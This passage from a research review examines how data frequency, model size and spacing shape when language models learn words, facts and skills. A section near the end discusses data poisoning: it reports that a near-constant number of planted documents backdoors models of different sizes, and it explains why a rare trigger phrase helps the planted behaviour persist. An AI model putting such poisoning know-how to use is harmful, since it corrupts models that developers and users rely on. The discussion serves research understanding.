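When learning is measured by surprisal, both word studies strongly support using frequency to predict the order in which words are learned. They support using it to predict the time in a much weaker sense, because the researchers fitted the relation between frequency and acquisition time after training had finished. A high share of explained variance also does not determine the slope of that relation. Under the 1/p rule, a word ten times rarer takes ten times as long to learn, but frequency would explain just as much of the variance if it took three times as long.

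A good fit on a logarithmic scale can still have sizeable errors when measured in training steps. If acquisition times typically differ from their average by a factor of three, a fit that explains 94% of the variance would typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.3, and one that explains 76% by a factor of about 1.7.

### Facts in twelve languages

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for 400,000 training steps, or about 1.7 trillion tokens. At each checkpoint, they asked it about the same 1,197 facts in 12 languages. They estimated a fact's frequency by counting the training documents that contain both its subject and its answer, as written in the language of the question.

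In English, the model answered about 80% of the questions correctly by step 50,000 and improved little afterwards. Across all the languages, the relation between frequency and recall was weak at steps 5,000 and 10,000 (about 20 and 41 billion tokens). The correlation between the logarithm of frequency and the probability of recall was 0.95 by step 30,000 (about 125 billion tokens) and 0.93 at step 400,000.

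These correlations are so high partly because they describe averages. A model either recalls a single fact or doesn't, so researchers can estimate a probability of recall only for a group of facts. Frequency can predict each group's average almost perfectly and still poorly predict whether the model recalls any one fact.

Liu and colleagues also tested predictions for single facts. For each language they chose the threshold that best separated the facts the final model recalled from those it didn't. The table shows six of the twelve languages.

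| Language | Best threshold (documents) | Facts classified correctly | Facts recalled despite being below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 108 | 82% | 7 |
| French | 19 | 64% | 134 |
| Spanish | 12 | 60% | 169 |
| Catalan | 2,506 | 63% | 384 |
| Russian | 370 | 72% | 330 |
| Arabic | 3,485 | 83% | 209 |

The English result is less impressive than it looks, because the model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so a rule that predicted success for every fact would have done almost as well. The threshold misclassified about 215 English facts, all but seven of which appeared in at least 108 documents but were still answered incorrectly by the model. These percentages are probably a little too high, since the researchers chose each threshold using the same facts they tested it on.

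The best document-count threshold was almost 300 times as high in Arabic as in Spanish, so no single threshold works for every language. Part of the difference comes from the counting method, because a search for "France" and "Paris" finds both English and French documents, while a search for the Arabic names finds only Arabic ones.

The model recalled many rare facts in languages other than English. In Catalan, the 384 below the threshold make up almost a third of all the facts tested. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model mostly learned these facts from English text, where they are common, and carried them over. They found that the model's internal representations of a question and its English translation were more alike for the rare facts it recalled than for those it missed.

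This explanation is plausible, but two details weaken it. Most of the rare facts the model recalled had few possible answers, such as a place's continent or a person's religion, so some may be lucky guesses. The difference in internal similarity also became clear only after about 50,000 steps, but the model already recalled more than 60% of these facts in Arabic, Greek and Korean by step 20,000.

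To the extent that facts carry over between languages, counting documents in only one language misses some of a model's useful exposures to a fact. That count would then predict failures that don't happen.

Liu and colleagues' results support using a fact's frequency to predict accuracy at a given checkpoint. They are also what we would expect if the model learned frequent facts first, but the researchers did not measure when it learned each fact. The results also do not show how the time needed to learn a fact depends on its frequency. By step 400,000, the model had been trained on about eight times as much text as by step 50,000. If learning a fact took a fixed number of exposures, the model should have learned facts up to eight times rarer by then. English accuracy barely changed, but the test contains few rare English facts, so it could easily have missed such gains.

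### Recall per exposure

Christoph and colleagues come closer to testing when models learn facts. They trained eight models on about 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia, two for each of four designs. Two of the designs, GPT-2 and Llama, are transformers. The other two, xLSTM and Mamba2, process text in sequence and keep a running summary of what came before. The researchers divided training into 42 parts. At the end of each part, they counted how often each fact had appeared so far and gave the model a multiple-choice test.

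They describe recall by the formula

F(x) = 1 − 0.88/(1 + x)^α

Here x is the number of times the fact has appeared in training so far, and α measures how much a model gains from additional exposures. The value 0.88 is the same for all models, but α varies by model. The table gives α for both sizes of each design and the final accuracy of the larger version.

| Design | α, about 200 million parameters | α, about 400 million parameters | Accuracy, count below 1,024 | Accuracy, count of 1,024 or more |
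|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.084 | 0.098 | 28.6% | 87.5% |
| Llama | 0.103 | 0.120 | 32.7% | 85.4% |
| xLSTM | 0.086 | 0.100 | 29.0% | 82.2% |
| Mamba2 | 0.087 | 0.106 | 30.5% | 81.4% |

Small differences in α correspond to large differences in the number of exposures needed. According to the formula, the larger GPT-2 recalls 44% of facts after 100 exposures, while the larger Llama, with almost the same number of parameters, reaches 44% after about 42. So to predict how soon a model will learn a fact, we need to know something about the model as well as how often the fact appears. Each design had only one run at each size, though, so some of the variation could be chance.

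The formula describes rare facts better than common ones. For the larger Llama, the formula gives 71% accuracy at a count of 10,000, but the model recalled 85% of all facts with a count of 1,024 or more.

The results from the 42 checkpoints matter most for predicting when a fact is learned. Christoph and colleagues grouped facts by how many times they had appeared so far, and found that accuracy in the low-count groups settled fairly early and then changed less and less. A fact that had appeared ten times by halfway through training was about as likely to be recalled as one that had appeared ten times by the end. If recall depends only on the count, the 1/p rule holds for the average of a group of facts.

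The rule doesn't hold at the very start of training, when the same number of exposures produced fewer correct answers. Christoph and colleagues suggest that a model first has to learn enough of the language to benefit from reading a fact.

*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports that accuracy on invented facts planted in the training text also rose roughly with the logarithm of their count. It suggests that overcounting may explain why facts in natural text appear to need more exposures.

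### Learning and forgetting at the same time

Gottesman and colleagues measured how many facts a model learned and forgot between checkpoints, which can't be determined from the total it gets right at each one. They know which Wikipedia passages their models were trained on at every step, so they could test a one-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps on the facts that had appeared since the previous test. For each fact, they recorded how many passages in that interval mentioned both the subject and the answer, and whether the model had gone from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

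The model learned frequent facts more often than rare ones, but it also forgot them more often. Between tests, it forgot 5.2% of the facts that appeared in 1,000 or more passages. It learned 8% of the facts that appeared in only one to ten passages.

A model may forget more of the frequent facts largely because it knows more of them, which would weaken the forgetting as evidence against the effect of frequency. Suppose that a model knows 60% of frequent facts and 5% of rare ones, and forgets a tenth of the facts it knows in each group. It then forgets 6% of all frequent facts but only 0.5% of all rare ones, even though the risk for each known fact is the same. To find out whether frequency protects a fact from being forgotten, we would need to know what share of the known facts the model forgot in each group.

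Frequency explains the timing of the gains less well. In every frequency group, the model learned the largest share of facts in the last 20,000 steps. If each fact needed a fixed number of exposures, the model should have learned most of the frequent facts much earlier and gained mainly rare ones at the end. The learning rate was lowest at the end, so larger updates can't explain the late gains, although smaller updates may disturb existing knowledge less. The period when the model learned the most facts also depended on the type of fact. It was between steps 80,000 and 100,000 for facts about countries and between 60,000 and 80,000 for facts about religion.

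The wording of a passage may also matter. Among facts that appeared in at least 1,000 passages, those the model got right had a larger share of passages that named both the subject and the answer, instead of using a pronoun or a phrase such as "the 47th president". This is only a correlation, because Gottesman and colleagues did not change the wording and retrain the model. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) notes that counts based on exact matches miss paraphrases.

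Models also forget frequent facts when developers continue training them on new documents. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* found that an entity's frequency was the best predictor of whether a model ever learned or kept updated facts about it. But models' knowledge of these facts improved for only a few training passes before declining for frequent entities, and they learned almost nothing about rare ones.

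Together, these results support predictions about which facts a model is likely to learn over a stretch of training, but not about when it will learn a particular fact. If a model learns a fact, forgets it and then learns it again, there may be no single time at which it acquired that fact.

### The late frequency effect in Pythia

One well-known result seems to contradict this. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) report that accuracy became linked to frequency only after 65,000 steps, about 45% of the way through training, and only in models with at least 2.8 billion parameters. They trained models of eight sizes on the same text in the same order, which makes the sizes unusually easy to compare.

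They tested the models on trivia questions and on the arithmetic problems that Razeghi and colleagues had given to GPT-J. For arithmetic, they counted how often the first number in each problem had appeared in the training text up to each checkpoint. The table shows the gap in multiplication accuracy, in percentage points, between problems with the most frequent tenth of first numbers and those with the least frequent tenth. The prompt included four worked examples in every column except the last.

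| Step | Tokens seen | 1 billion parameters | 2.8 billion | 12 billion | 2.8 billion, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 27 billion | 8 | 13 | 13 | 9 |
| 39,000 | 82 billion | 12 | 34 | 29 | 9 |
| 65,000 | 136 billion | 13 | 34 | 47 | 11 |
| 91,000 | 191 billion | 11 | 46 | 58 | 5 |
| 117,000 | 245 billion | 11 | 67 | 72 | 7 |
| 143,000 | 300 billion | 13 | 66 | 76 | 4 |

In both larger models, the gap was already about 30 points at step 39,000 and grew over most of the remaining run, so these figures don't show a sudden change at step 65,000. When the prompt contained no examples, the gap in the 2.8-billion-parameter model stayed between 4 and 11 points and did not grow. The model was trained on the same text in both cases, so the size of the gap must also depend on how the model is tested.

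A model that can't multiply gets common and rare numbers wrong alike, so its accuracy can't depend on frequency. Biderman and colleagues note that models with fewer than a billion parameters did badly on arithmetic even late in training and with 16 examples in the prompt. A wide gap in accuracy between common and rare numbers could open only once a model had learned something about multiplication and how to answer the question. Multiplication is in this sense a composite skill, and how often a number appears only partly determines when a model can multiply it.

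Once the gap opened, accuracy was higher on frequent numbers, as we would expect if frequent items are learned first. By the end of training, the 2.8-billion-parameter model was 66 percentage points more accurate on problems with the most frequent numbers than on those with the rarest, so its accuracy on the rarest was at most 34%. But Razeghi and colleagues pointed out that many common numbers are also easier to multiply.

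### Do the findings conflict?

The studies differ in what they tested and how, so they support different kinds of prediction:

| Study | What the model had to do | How the researchers measured learning | What the results support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and Bergen | Predict a word | Average surprisal over many sentences | Order, strongly; time only with a relation fitted afterwards |
| Chang and colleagues | Predict a token in one context | Surprisal at that place | Order, less closely; time only with a relation fitted afterwards |
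| Liu and colleagues | Answer a question in one of 12 languages | Whether the output contained the answer | Accuracy at a checkpoint |
| Christoph and colleagues | Choose among possible answers | Accuracy for facts with similar counts | Accuracy at a checkpoint; average time for groups of facts |
| Gottesman and colleagues | Complete a sentence with the answer | Changes between right and wrong | Gains and losses between checkpoints |
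| Biderman and colleagues | Solve a sum or answer a trivia question | Accuracy for terms with similar counts | Accuracy at a checkpoint |

Surprisal can reveal very small improvements. If the probability of the right word rises from one in 30,000 to one in 1,000, surprisal falls by about 5 bits, but the model still almost never gives that word as its answer. Frequency can therefore affect surprisal within the first thousand steps and accuracy only much later.

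The apparent delay also depends on whether time is measured as a share of training or in tokens. The frequency effect appeared 45% of the way through Pythia's training, at step 65,000, but less than 8% of the way through OLMo's. In tokens, the two are close. Step 65,000 corresponds to 136 billion tokens, and the gap in the larger Pythia models was already wide at 82 billion. The relation in OLMo was weak at 41 billion tokens and strong by 125 billion. The tasks are too different for the agreement to mean much, but there is no sign that the effect came later in Pythia.

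The effect also doesn't require a large model. Christoph and colleagues' smallest model had 172 million parameters and was trained on only about 5 billion tokens. On the multiple-choice test, it was right about 82% of the time on facts with a count of 1,024 or more and 27% on the rest. Choosing among listed answers is easier than calculating a product, and Wikipedia is unusually rich in facts, so the minimum of 2.8 billion parameters seems specific to Pythia's tasks and training text.

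The form of the test can also change when a fact seems to have been learned. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that models become able to produce a fact and to recognise it at different points in training, in the same order across model families and sizes. A multiple-choice test and an open question could therefore give different acquisition times for the same fact in the same run. To test whether frequency predicts those times, researchers would have to track the probability of the right answer for each fact separately, as the word studies do for tokens, and compare it with the fact's count at every checkpoint.

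## How do model size and spacing change the effect of frequency?

A large language model can learn a skill that is too rare for a small one to learn, however long the small one trains. Spacing also seems to matter, because a model can learn less from the same number of examples if they arrive in bunches with long gaps between them. Neither result fits a fixed exposure threshold, since the number of exposures a skill needs would depend on the model and on what else it is learning.

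In the Chinchilla law, the term A/N^α depends only on the number of parameters, N, so more data can't reduce it. The law therefore implies that a small model trained forever would still have some loss that a larger model could remove. Huang and colleagues built a simple network to work out which skills make up that loss.

### Which features a small network keeps

The network learns several tasks at once. The answers in each task depend on several features of the input, and no two tasks share a feature. Each feature has a strength, λ, which is the loss that remains on its task if the network ignores that feature. All the input passes through one shared layer with N units, so the network can keep at most N features across all tasks.

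If task k has frequency p_k and its j-th strongest feature has strength λ_kj, the average loss is the sum of p_k · λ_kj over every feature the network has not kept. To make that sum as small as possible, the network should keep the N features with the highest utility:

u_kj = p_k · λ_kj

This is the same product of frequency and loss reduction that ranks quanta in the quantization model. Here it ranks features instead of whole tasks, so a network can learn part of a common task, then part of a rare one, then more of the common one.

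Suppose two tasks have frequencies 0.92 and 0.08, and the j-th feature in each has strength 1/j². The table shows which feature each extra unit adds and what share of each task's total signal the network then captures.

| Width N | Feature added | Utility | Common task captured | Rare task captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common, first | 0.920 | 61% | 0% |
| 2 | Common, second | 0.230 | 76% | 0% |
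| 3 | Common, third | 0.102 | 83% | 0% |
| 4 | Rare, first | 0.080 | 83% | 61% |
| 5 | Common, fourth | 0.058 | 87% | 61% |
| 6 | Common, fifth | 0.037 | 89% | 61% |
| 7 | Common, sixth | 0.026 | 91% | 61% |
| 8 | Rare, second | 0.020 | 91% | 76% |

In the mixture, the rare task's critical width, the smallest at which the network learns any of it, is 4. A network of width 3 would capture 83% of the rare task if it trained on that task alone. Trained on both tasks, it captures none of the rare one, because the common task's third feature lowers the average loss by 0.102 and the rare task's first feature would lower it by only 0.080.

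By the same calculation, a network of width N learns nothing about the rare task if the task's frequency is below 1/(N² + 1). This threshold is 10% for width 3, 5.9% for width 4 and 1% for width 10, and training for longer doesn't change it.

Huang and colleagues checked the theory by training networks of different widths on 32 tasks for 100,000 steps. The loss on each task matched the prediction. When they extended some runs to a million steps, the tasks that didn't fit in the network still did no better than guessing the average answer. In a simpler version, each task had a single feature and all the features were equally strong. The theory predicts that the k-th most frequent task then needs a width of k, and the results matched this as closely as the tested widths could show. In another version, the rarer tasks drew on more features. Two features covered 90% of the most common task's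 signal, while the rarest task needed twelve. Utility, rather than frequency alone, then predicted which features the network kept.

The theorem describes what a network keeps after training. Huang and colleagues expect training to pick up features in the same order, but the theorem doesn't cover this. The tasks in the theory also have no features in common, so it doesn't account for one task helping with another.

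### Planted tasks in language models

Huang and colleagues tested whether language models behave the same way by training OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They inserted their two invented tasks into this text. Each of the 100 task tokens stands for a secret number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, a third token shows whether the first number is smaller than the second. In the addition task, the third token stands for the last two digits of the sum. Half of the 10,000 possible pairs never appeared in training, so a model that had only memorised examples would fail on them.

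The planted frequencies ranged from 7.8 × 10⁻³ down to 2.4 × 10⁻⁸. The lowest is one example in every ten batches of about 4 million tokens. Within each run, the models learned tasks in order of frequency. This held for the comparison task at its various planted frequencies and for two natural tasks, simple sums and phrases such as "it has increased from 20 to". Huang and colleagues could only estimate the frequencies of the natural tasks by searching the text. Only the larger models learned the rarest planted versions. On the addition task, only larger models trained on it fairly often went beyond memorising and solved pairs that were not in their training data.

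The effect of model size depended on frequency. With 10 to 100 comparison examples per batch, all the models followed about the same path: models with the same loss on ordinary text had roughly the same loss on the planted task. Larger models reached each point on the path sooner. With one example per batch, the smaller models left this path one after another, and their loss on the task stopped falling. A full run at that rate has about 50,000 examples. That was enough for the larger models, but for the smaller ones, either it was too few or no number would have been enough.

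The smaller models may have been at a disadvantage because all five sizes used the same initial learning rate, and small models often do better with a higher one.

Huang and colleagues present their account as one of several complementary explanations, since larger models can also represent more and learn more from each example. They note that they did not test much larger models, or models trained on far more text than usual for their size. They chose frequencies similar to those of natural tasks, so extremely rare or common tasks might behave differently. In the language models, they varied only frequency, because the complexity of a natural task is hard to define.

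### Equal frequency, wider gaps

Capacity explains what a fully trained network can hold, but not how a model learns a task whose examples are far apart in training, since updates for other tasks could erase what it learned from the previous one.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single unit and two tasks. The unit points in some direction, and θ is the angle between that direction and the one that solves the common task. At θ = 0 the unit serves the common task perfectly and the rare task not at all. A rare example increases θ a little. Near zero, each common example then multiplies θ by about 1 − 2η, where η is the learning rate, so after G common examples the remaining angle is

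θ_G ≈ e^(−2ηG) · θ₀

Training on 35 examples of the common task erases half the progress on the rare task, and training on 100 erases 86%, when η = 0.01. If the network has two units, each can learn one task, and the tasks no longer interfere with each other.

Wider networks generally reduce this interference. A common task changes the network only through the part of its signal that the network hasn't yet captured. Once a wide network has captured nearly all of that signal, the common task's gradients become weak and stop overwriting what the network has learned from other tasks. A narrow network always has more of the common task to learn. If a rare feature has lower utility than the weakest common feature the network holds, the network repeatedly learns and forgets it.

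To test the effect of gaps, the researchers withheld the rarest task for up to 1,280 steps at a time and then put all the missed examples into one batch, so the overall frequency stayed the same. Networks of every width learned less of the rare task when the gaps were longer, but the drop was much larger in narrow networks. They learned some of the task from each batch of rare examples and lost almost all of it before the next, while wide networks kept enough to build on.

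The same test in the language models used one comparison example in every batch, 10 in every tenth batch, and so on up to 100 in every hundredth. Short gaps made almost no difference to the final loss on the task, while long ones raised it. Larger models retained more between bunches of examples. In the 20-million-parameter model, the gradient from ordinary text often pointed partly along the direction that mattered for the task, with an average cosine similarity of 0.10 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). In the 1-billion-parameter model the similarity was practically zero, so ordinary text hardly disturbed what the model had learned about the task.

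These measurements are good evidence that small models forget more between exposures, but weaker evidence that forgetting explains the whole effect of spacing. In the one-unit example, a rare update multiplies a small θ by about 1 + 2η and a common update by 1 − 2η. The order of the updates doesn't change the product, so spacing alone would make no difference there. But 100 planted examples produce one update if they share a batch and 100 updates if each is in a separate batch. Adam limits how much a single update can change any parameter, so bunched examples may teach less partly because the model can't make full use of them at once. An experiment that varied the gaps without changing the number of examples per batch would separate the two effects, although it would also have to change the frequency or the length of the run.

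### How quickly planted facts fade

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured forgetting step by step. They continued training partly trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on their usual text, and inserted 120 passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. A third of the passages appeared ten times in identical form, 100 steps apart. Another third appeared ten times in different wording, and the rest appeared once. Training then continued for 1,500 steps without the passages.

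The researchers tested each fact by removing the end of a sentence and measuring the probability the model gave the missing words. This probability rose within a few steps of every exposure, then declined until the next one. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more per exposure than the smaller one. A model trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more per exposure than one trained on 170 billion, so longer training doesn't seem to make a model better at absorbing new facts.

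The share of the gain that the model retained fell linearly with the logarithm of time. In the 7-billion-parameter model partway through training, each tenfold increase in the number of steps lowered that share by another 21 to 25 percentage points on original or reworded sentences. For repeated passages, the model retained about 60% of the gain on the original sentences after 100 steps and 35% after 1,000, according to the fitted line.

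This experiment also helps separate the effect of how often a fact appears from the effect of how varied its wording is. Ten identical passages raised the probabilities more than ten reworded ones, even on test sentences with new wording. But the gains from identical passages faded faster, and by 1,000 steps after the insertions stopped, the two groups were at similar levels. At ten exposures, varied wording seems to slow forgetting without greatly changing how much the model learns.

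Chang, Park and colleagues extended the fitted lines to the point where the gain would reach zero. The table gives the interval up to that point for reworded passages and reworded test sentences, in models that had already read about 500 billion tokens. The last column gives the same interval divided by the batch size.

| Parameters | Tokens per batch | Tokens until the gain is gone | Steps until the gain is gone |
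|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4.2 million | 22 billion | 5,200 |
| 7 billion | 4.2 million | 87 billion | 21,000 |
| 7 billion | 0.26 million | 2.5 billion | 9,400 |

They conclude that there is a "learnability threshold", an interval between exposures beyond which a model can't accumulate knowledge of a fact. For the 7-billion-parameter model with normal batches, a fact would have to appear more than once in 87 billion tokens, or about 23 times in a run of 2 trillion. The model would never learn a rarer fact, however long it trained. Smaller batches shorten the interval by a factor of 35 in tokens but only about 2 in steps, so forgetting seems to depend mainly on the number of updates between exposures.

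This threshold is inferred from a long extrapolation. The 1,500 steps of further training cover about 6 billion tokens, and the estimate of 87 billion is about 14 times that. A straight line against the logarithm of time has to reach zero eventually, whereas many other curves that fit the same points would level off above zero. If even a small part of each gain were permanent, enough exposures would teach the fact at any frequency. The researchers caution that the threshold in ordinary training may differ from their estimate and will probably vary between types of fact. They also measured only probabilities, not when the models could produce the right answer.

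### When a fact is too rare to be worth storing

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence that seeing a fact many times may not be enough for a model to learn it, in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They invented biographies with five facts each, such as a birth date and an employer, and mixed them with educational web pages. The mixing ratio, r, is the share of the training text made up of biographies. The sentences about each person changed from one exposure to the next.

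A model with 70 million parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens that included 320,000 biographies, recalled almost none of the facts when biographies made up 25% or less of the training data. Its accuracy began to climb only when that share passed 30%. A model with 410 million parameters and four times as many biographies recalled almost nothing at 30% and 80% of the facts at a 40% share. With the share held fixed, recall jumped in a similar way as models grew. The same pattern appeared when exercises on calculating the slope of a line replaced the biographies, so it isn't limited to facts.

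To check whether the models just needed more training, they extended the smaller model's run at r = 0.2 to 512 billion tokens. Accuracy was still near zero, even though each biography had appeared about 3,000 times by then.

The time the smaller model took to reach a given accuracy grew in proportion to 1/r as r fell from 0.8 to about 0.4, as the 1/p rule predicts. Below 0.4, it grew much faster. At r = 0.25, it was at least 2.9 times what a power law fitted to the higher ratios predicted, and more than twice what an exponential curve predicted. Testing the 1/p rule only on the more frequent biographies would not have revealed this change.

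Gu and colleagues explain the jump by competition for capacity. A fully trained model should use each unit of capacity wherever it reduces the average loss most. Storing a fact reduces the loss in proportion to how often the fact appears. Using the same capacity for web text reduces the loss by an amount that shrinks as the model grows, because a larger model has already learned the most useful patterns. If f is the frequency of a fact in the mixture, M is the model's capacity and the loss on web text falls as M^(−α), the fact is worth storing only when f exceeds a threshold proportional to

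1 / M^(α+1)

Facts with the same frequency all cross this threshold together, which is why accuracy jumps.

The same reasoning applies to Huang and colleagues' network. In the two-task example, the loss left on the common task after N features falls roughly as 1/N, so α is 1 and the threshold frequency should fall as 1/N². The exact result was 1/(N² + 1).

To test the formula, Gu and colleagues gave 100 groups of biographies different frequencies and found the frequency below which each model's accuracy dropped under 80%. This threshold fell as M^(−1.15), compared with the M^(−1.28) they had predicted from the loss on web text. At the measured rate, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times as rare. They found a roughly similar trend in published models from the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, using Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for frequency, though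 the slope varied between families.

The theory also implies that discarding data can increase what a model learns. With 1.28 million biographies, the 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing. Keeping only half of them, so that each appeared twice as often, raised accuracy to 37%, while keeping 62.5% left it near zero.

Training on natural text should rarely produce such sharp jumps, because the facts in it differ in frequency and difficulty. Gu and colleagues make this point too, and argue that the threshold still applies to each fact separately.

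### Stored bits per parameter

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured capacity in this sense. They trained models only on invented biographies and calculated the minimum number of bits a model must have stored to recall their details as accurately as it did. For example, a birth city drawn at random from 200 possibilities takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6, bits to store.

When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures per fact, they stored about 1 bit. A tenfold increase in exposures therefore only doubles what a model can store, provided that nothing else competes for the space. The figure of 2 bits is not settled, since *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits for GPT-style models.

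These figures suggest that the small model in the mixing experiment had more than enough capacity to store the biographies. If they drew on lists of cities, employers and so on as long as Allen-Zhu and Li's, the facts about 320,000 people would take up about 15 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 70 million parameters could hold about nine times as much. Learning web text was apparently a better use of that capacity than storing the biographies.

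Allen-Zhu and Li also added text with no useful knowledge (junk) until it made up seven-eighths of the tokens. They report the results relative to the capacity without junk at 100 exposures, which is about 1 bit per parameter. The table converts these results to bits.

| Exposures per fact | Bits per parameter without junk | Bits per parameter with seven-eighths junk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 |
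| 300 | not reported | 0.33 |
| 600 | not reported | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.77 |

Each row compares two frequencies at the same number of exposures. Adding the junk cuts every fact's frequency to an eighth, and stored knowledge falls by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures but only 2.6 at 1,000. In the last column, where the mixture stays the same, increasing exposures tenfold raises storage about 15-fold. Both frequency and the number of exposures matter, and more exposures can make up for much of the harm from a low frequency.

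That seems to contradict the mixing experiment, in which 3,000 exposures had no effect even though useful text made up a larger share of the data. The other text may account for the difference. Web pages contain a nearly endless supply of patterns, which keep competing with the facts for the model's capacity, whereas the model may soon learn all it can from junk. If so, the threshold frequency for learning a fact would vary with the other text in the data mixture.

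In another test, when every useful passage began with a special token, junk reduced capacity at 100 exposures by a factor of 2 instead of 20. The token didn't change the frequency or count of any fact or make the facts more useful for prediction, so competition for capacity alone can't explain the harm from junk. Interference is a plausible explanation. The token may let the model handle useful passages with partly separate parameters, which updates from junk then disturb less.

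### Does frequency or count matter?

Some evidence on facts suggests that the number of times a model sees a fact (its count) matters more than the fact's frequency in the data. Merullo and colleagues found that thresholds for linear representation were much closer together when measured as counts than as frequencies, and in Christoph and colleagues' models, a fact's count predicted recall at most points in training. The mixing experiment and Huang and colleagues' planted tasks suggest that frequency matters more, since a small model failed even after thousands of exposures.

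These results are compatible if learning a skill depends on two conditions. The skill must be frequent enough, given the model's size and the rest of the data, that training doesn't keep replacing it with something more useful. It must also have appeared enough times for the model to learn it. Well above the frequency threshold, only the second condition matters, and the 1/p rule roughly holds. The 70-million-parameter model behaved this way when biographies made up more than 40% of its text. Near the threshold, the number of appearances needed rises steeply, and below it the model doesn't learn the skill however many times it appears.

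A finding about data poisoning, in which someone plants documents in the training text to teach a model an unwanted behaviour, seems harder to explain. In 2025, Souly and colleagues reported that a nearly constant number of planted documents was enough to poison models of very different sizes. The larger models had trained on far more ordinary text, so the planted documents made up a much smaller share of their training data. If frequency mattered, one might expect the larger models to need more planted documents.

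But larger models also have lower frequency thresholds, which nearly cancels the dilution from training on more text. Suppose one model is ten times as large as another and trains on ten times as much text. The same number of planted documents then has a tenth of the frequency, but by Gu and colleagues' measured exponent, the threshold is about a fourteenth of the smaller model's. The number of documents needed to reach the threshold would therefore fall by about 30%, which is not far from constant. So their results would predict something close to the poisoning result even if frequency alone determined what a model keeps.

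The planted behaviour is also unusually easy to learn and retain. All the documents teach one association, while the biographies contained more than a million separate facts. A distinctive phrase triggers the behaviour and hardly ever occurs elsewhere, so ordinary text causes little interference, much as a marker protected the useful passages in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment. The text after the phrase is very hard to predict without the association, so learning it greatly reduces the loss each time the phrase appears, and its utility can be high despite its low frequency.

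The two explanations lead to different predictions when a model stays the same size but its training text grows. If frequency sets the limit, a fixed number of planted documents should eventually become too rare to have any effect. If other text barely interferes with the planted association, the same number should keep working however much text the developer adds.

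## When is a rarer skill learned before a more common one?

A model can learn a rarer skill before a more common one if the rarer skill is much easier, if the common skill builds on it, or if other things the model is learning help with the rarer skill. Researchers have produced the first two effects in small networks and simulations whose tasks they designed. In language models the causes are hard to tell apart, because skills that are difficult or that combine several others also tend to be rare in text.

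### Harder skills take more examples

Parity puzzles let researchers vary difficulty while holding frequency fixed. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to perform three tasks on each string of 32 bits. Every string was an example of all three tasks, so the tasks were equally frequent. Two tasks depended on two bits each, and the third depended on four other bits. The network learned the two-bit tasks early and the four-bit task much later.

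In a four-bit parity task, any three of the bits predict the answer no better than none, so the network gets little training signal until it has nearly found the whole set. There are 496 ways to choose two bits from 32, and 35,960 ways to choose four. These numbers are only a rough guide to learning time, because gradient descent doesn't try the sets one by one, but Liu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the time grows exponentially with the number of bits in the set.

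They also worked out how large a difference in frequency would have had the same effect. A simple model of training matched the first 2,000 steps of the four-bit task when they treated that task as about 220 times rarer than the other two. After that, a factor of about 12 fit better. A two-bit task could therefore be many times rarer than this four-bit task and still be learned first. They explain that the gradients for a parity task are tiny at the random starting point and grow once the network gets near a solution. Because the factor changes during training, no single difficulty factor, like the c in c/p, describes the whole learning curve.

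Natural skills have no measure of difficulty equivalent to the number of bits. To correct a forecast based on frequency for difficulty, a researcher usually has to train a model to measure that difficulty, which the forecast was meant to avoid.

### Skills that compete for the same parameters

Liu and colleagues built three models of training, each simpler than the last, to explain why a network often starts to learn one skill just as it finishes another. They call this the Domino effect.

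The Geometry model, which they also used to compare optimizers, represents each skill i as a direction tᵢ in the space of possible parameters. The network's level on the skill is how far the parameters θ have moved in that direction from their starting point θ₀:

sᵢ = (θ − θ₀) · tᵢ

A skill's level starts at 0 and reaches 1 when the skill is fully learned. If there are at least as many dimensions as skills, the skills' directions can all be at right angles, so a step toward one skill doesn't change the level of any other. If there are more skills than dimensions, some directions must overlap. With up to 100 skills in 10 dimensions, the network never learned some skills, and it became worse than guessing on others because more common skills moved the parameters in the wrong direction.

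Overlap can also help a rare skill. Suppose a common skill helps on 10% of examples, a rare one helps on 0.1%, and the overlap between their directions is 0.3 (1 means identical and 0 means at right angles). Under plain gradient descent, the initial pull toward the rare skill is 0.001 from its own examples plus 0.3 × 0.1 from the common skill's examples, or 0.031. A third skill that helps on 1% of examples and overlaps with no other skill has a pull of 0.010, so learning initially moves about three times as fast toward the rare skill as toward the third, even though the third is ten times as frequent.

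This help ends once the network has learned the common skill, when the rare skill is only about 30% of the way to full strength. The network acquires the rare skill before the third one if the threshold for acquisition is 25%, but much later if the threshold is 90%.

The Resource model leaves out the directions and keeps only the competition. It is designed to imitate sign descent and similar optimizers, in which skills compete to determine which way each parameter moves. If uᵢ = 1 − sᵢ is what remains to be learned of skill i, then

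duᵢ/dt = −η · pᵢuᵢ / (p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + N₀)

Each skill's share of the learning is proportional to its frequency times how much of the skill is left to learn. The constant N₀ represents updates wasted on noise. It increases with the learning rate and gradient noise, and decreases with batch size.

In this model uᵢ^(1/pᵢ) is the same for every skill at any given moment. A more frequent skill therefore always has less left to learn, so competition alone can't reverse the order. It does change the times. From Liu and colleagues' solution, the time at which skill i is 90% learned is

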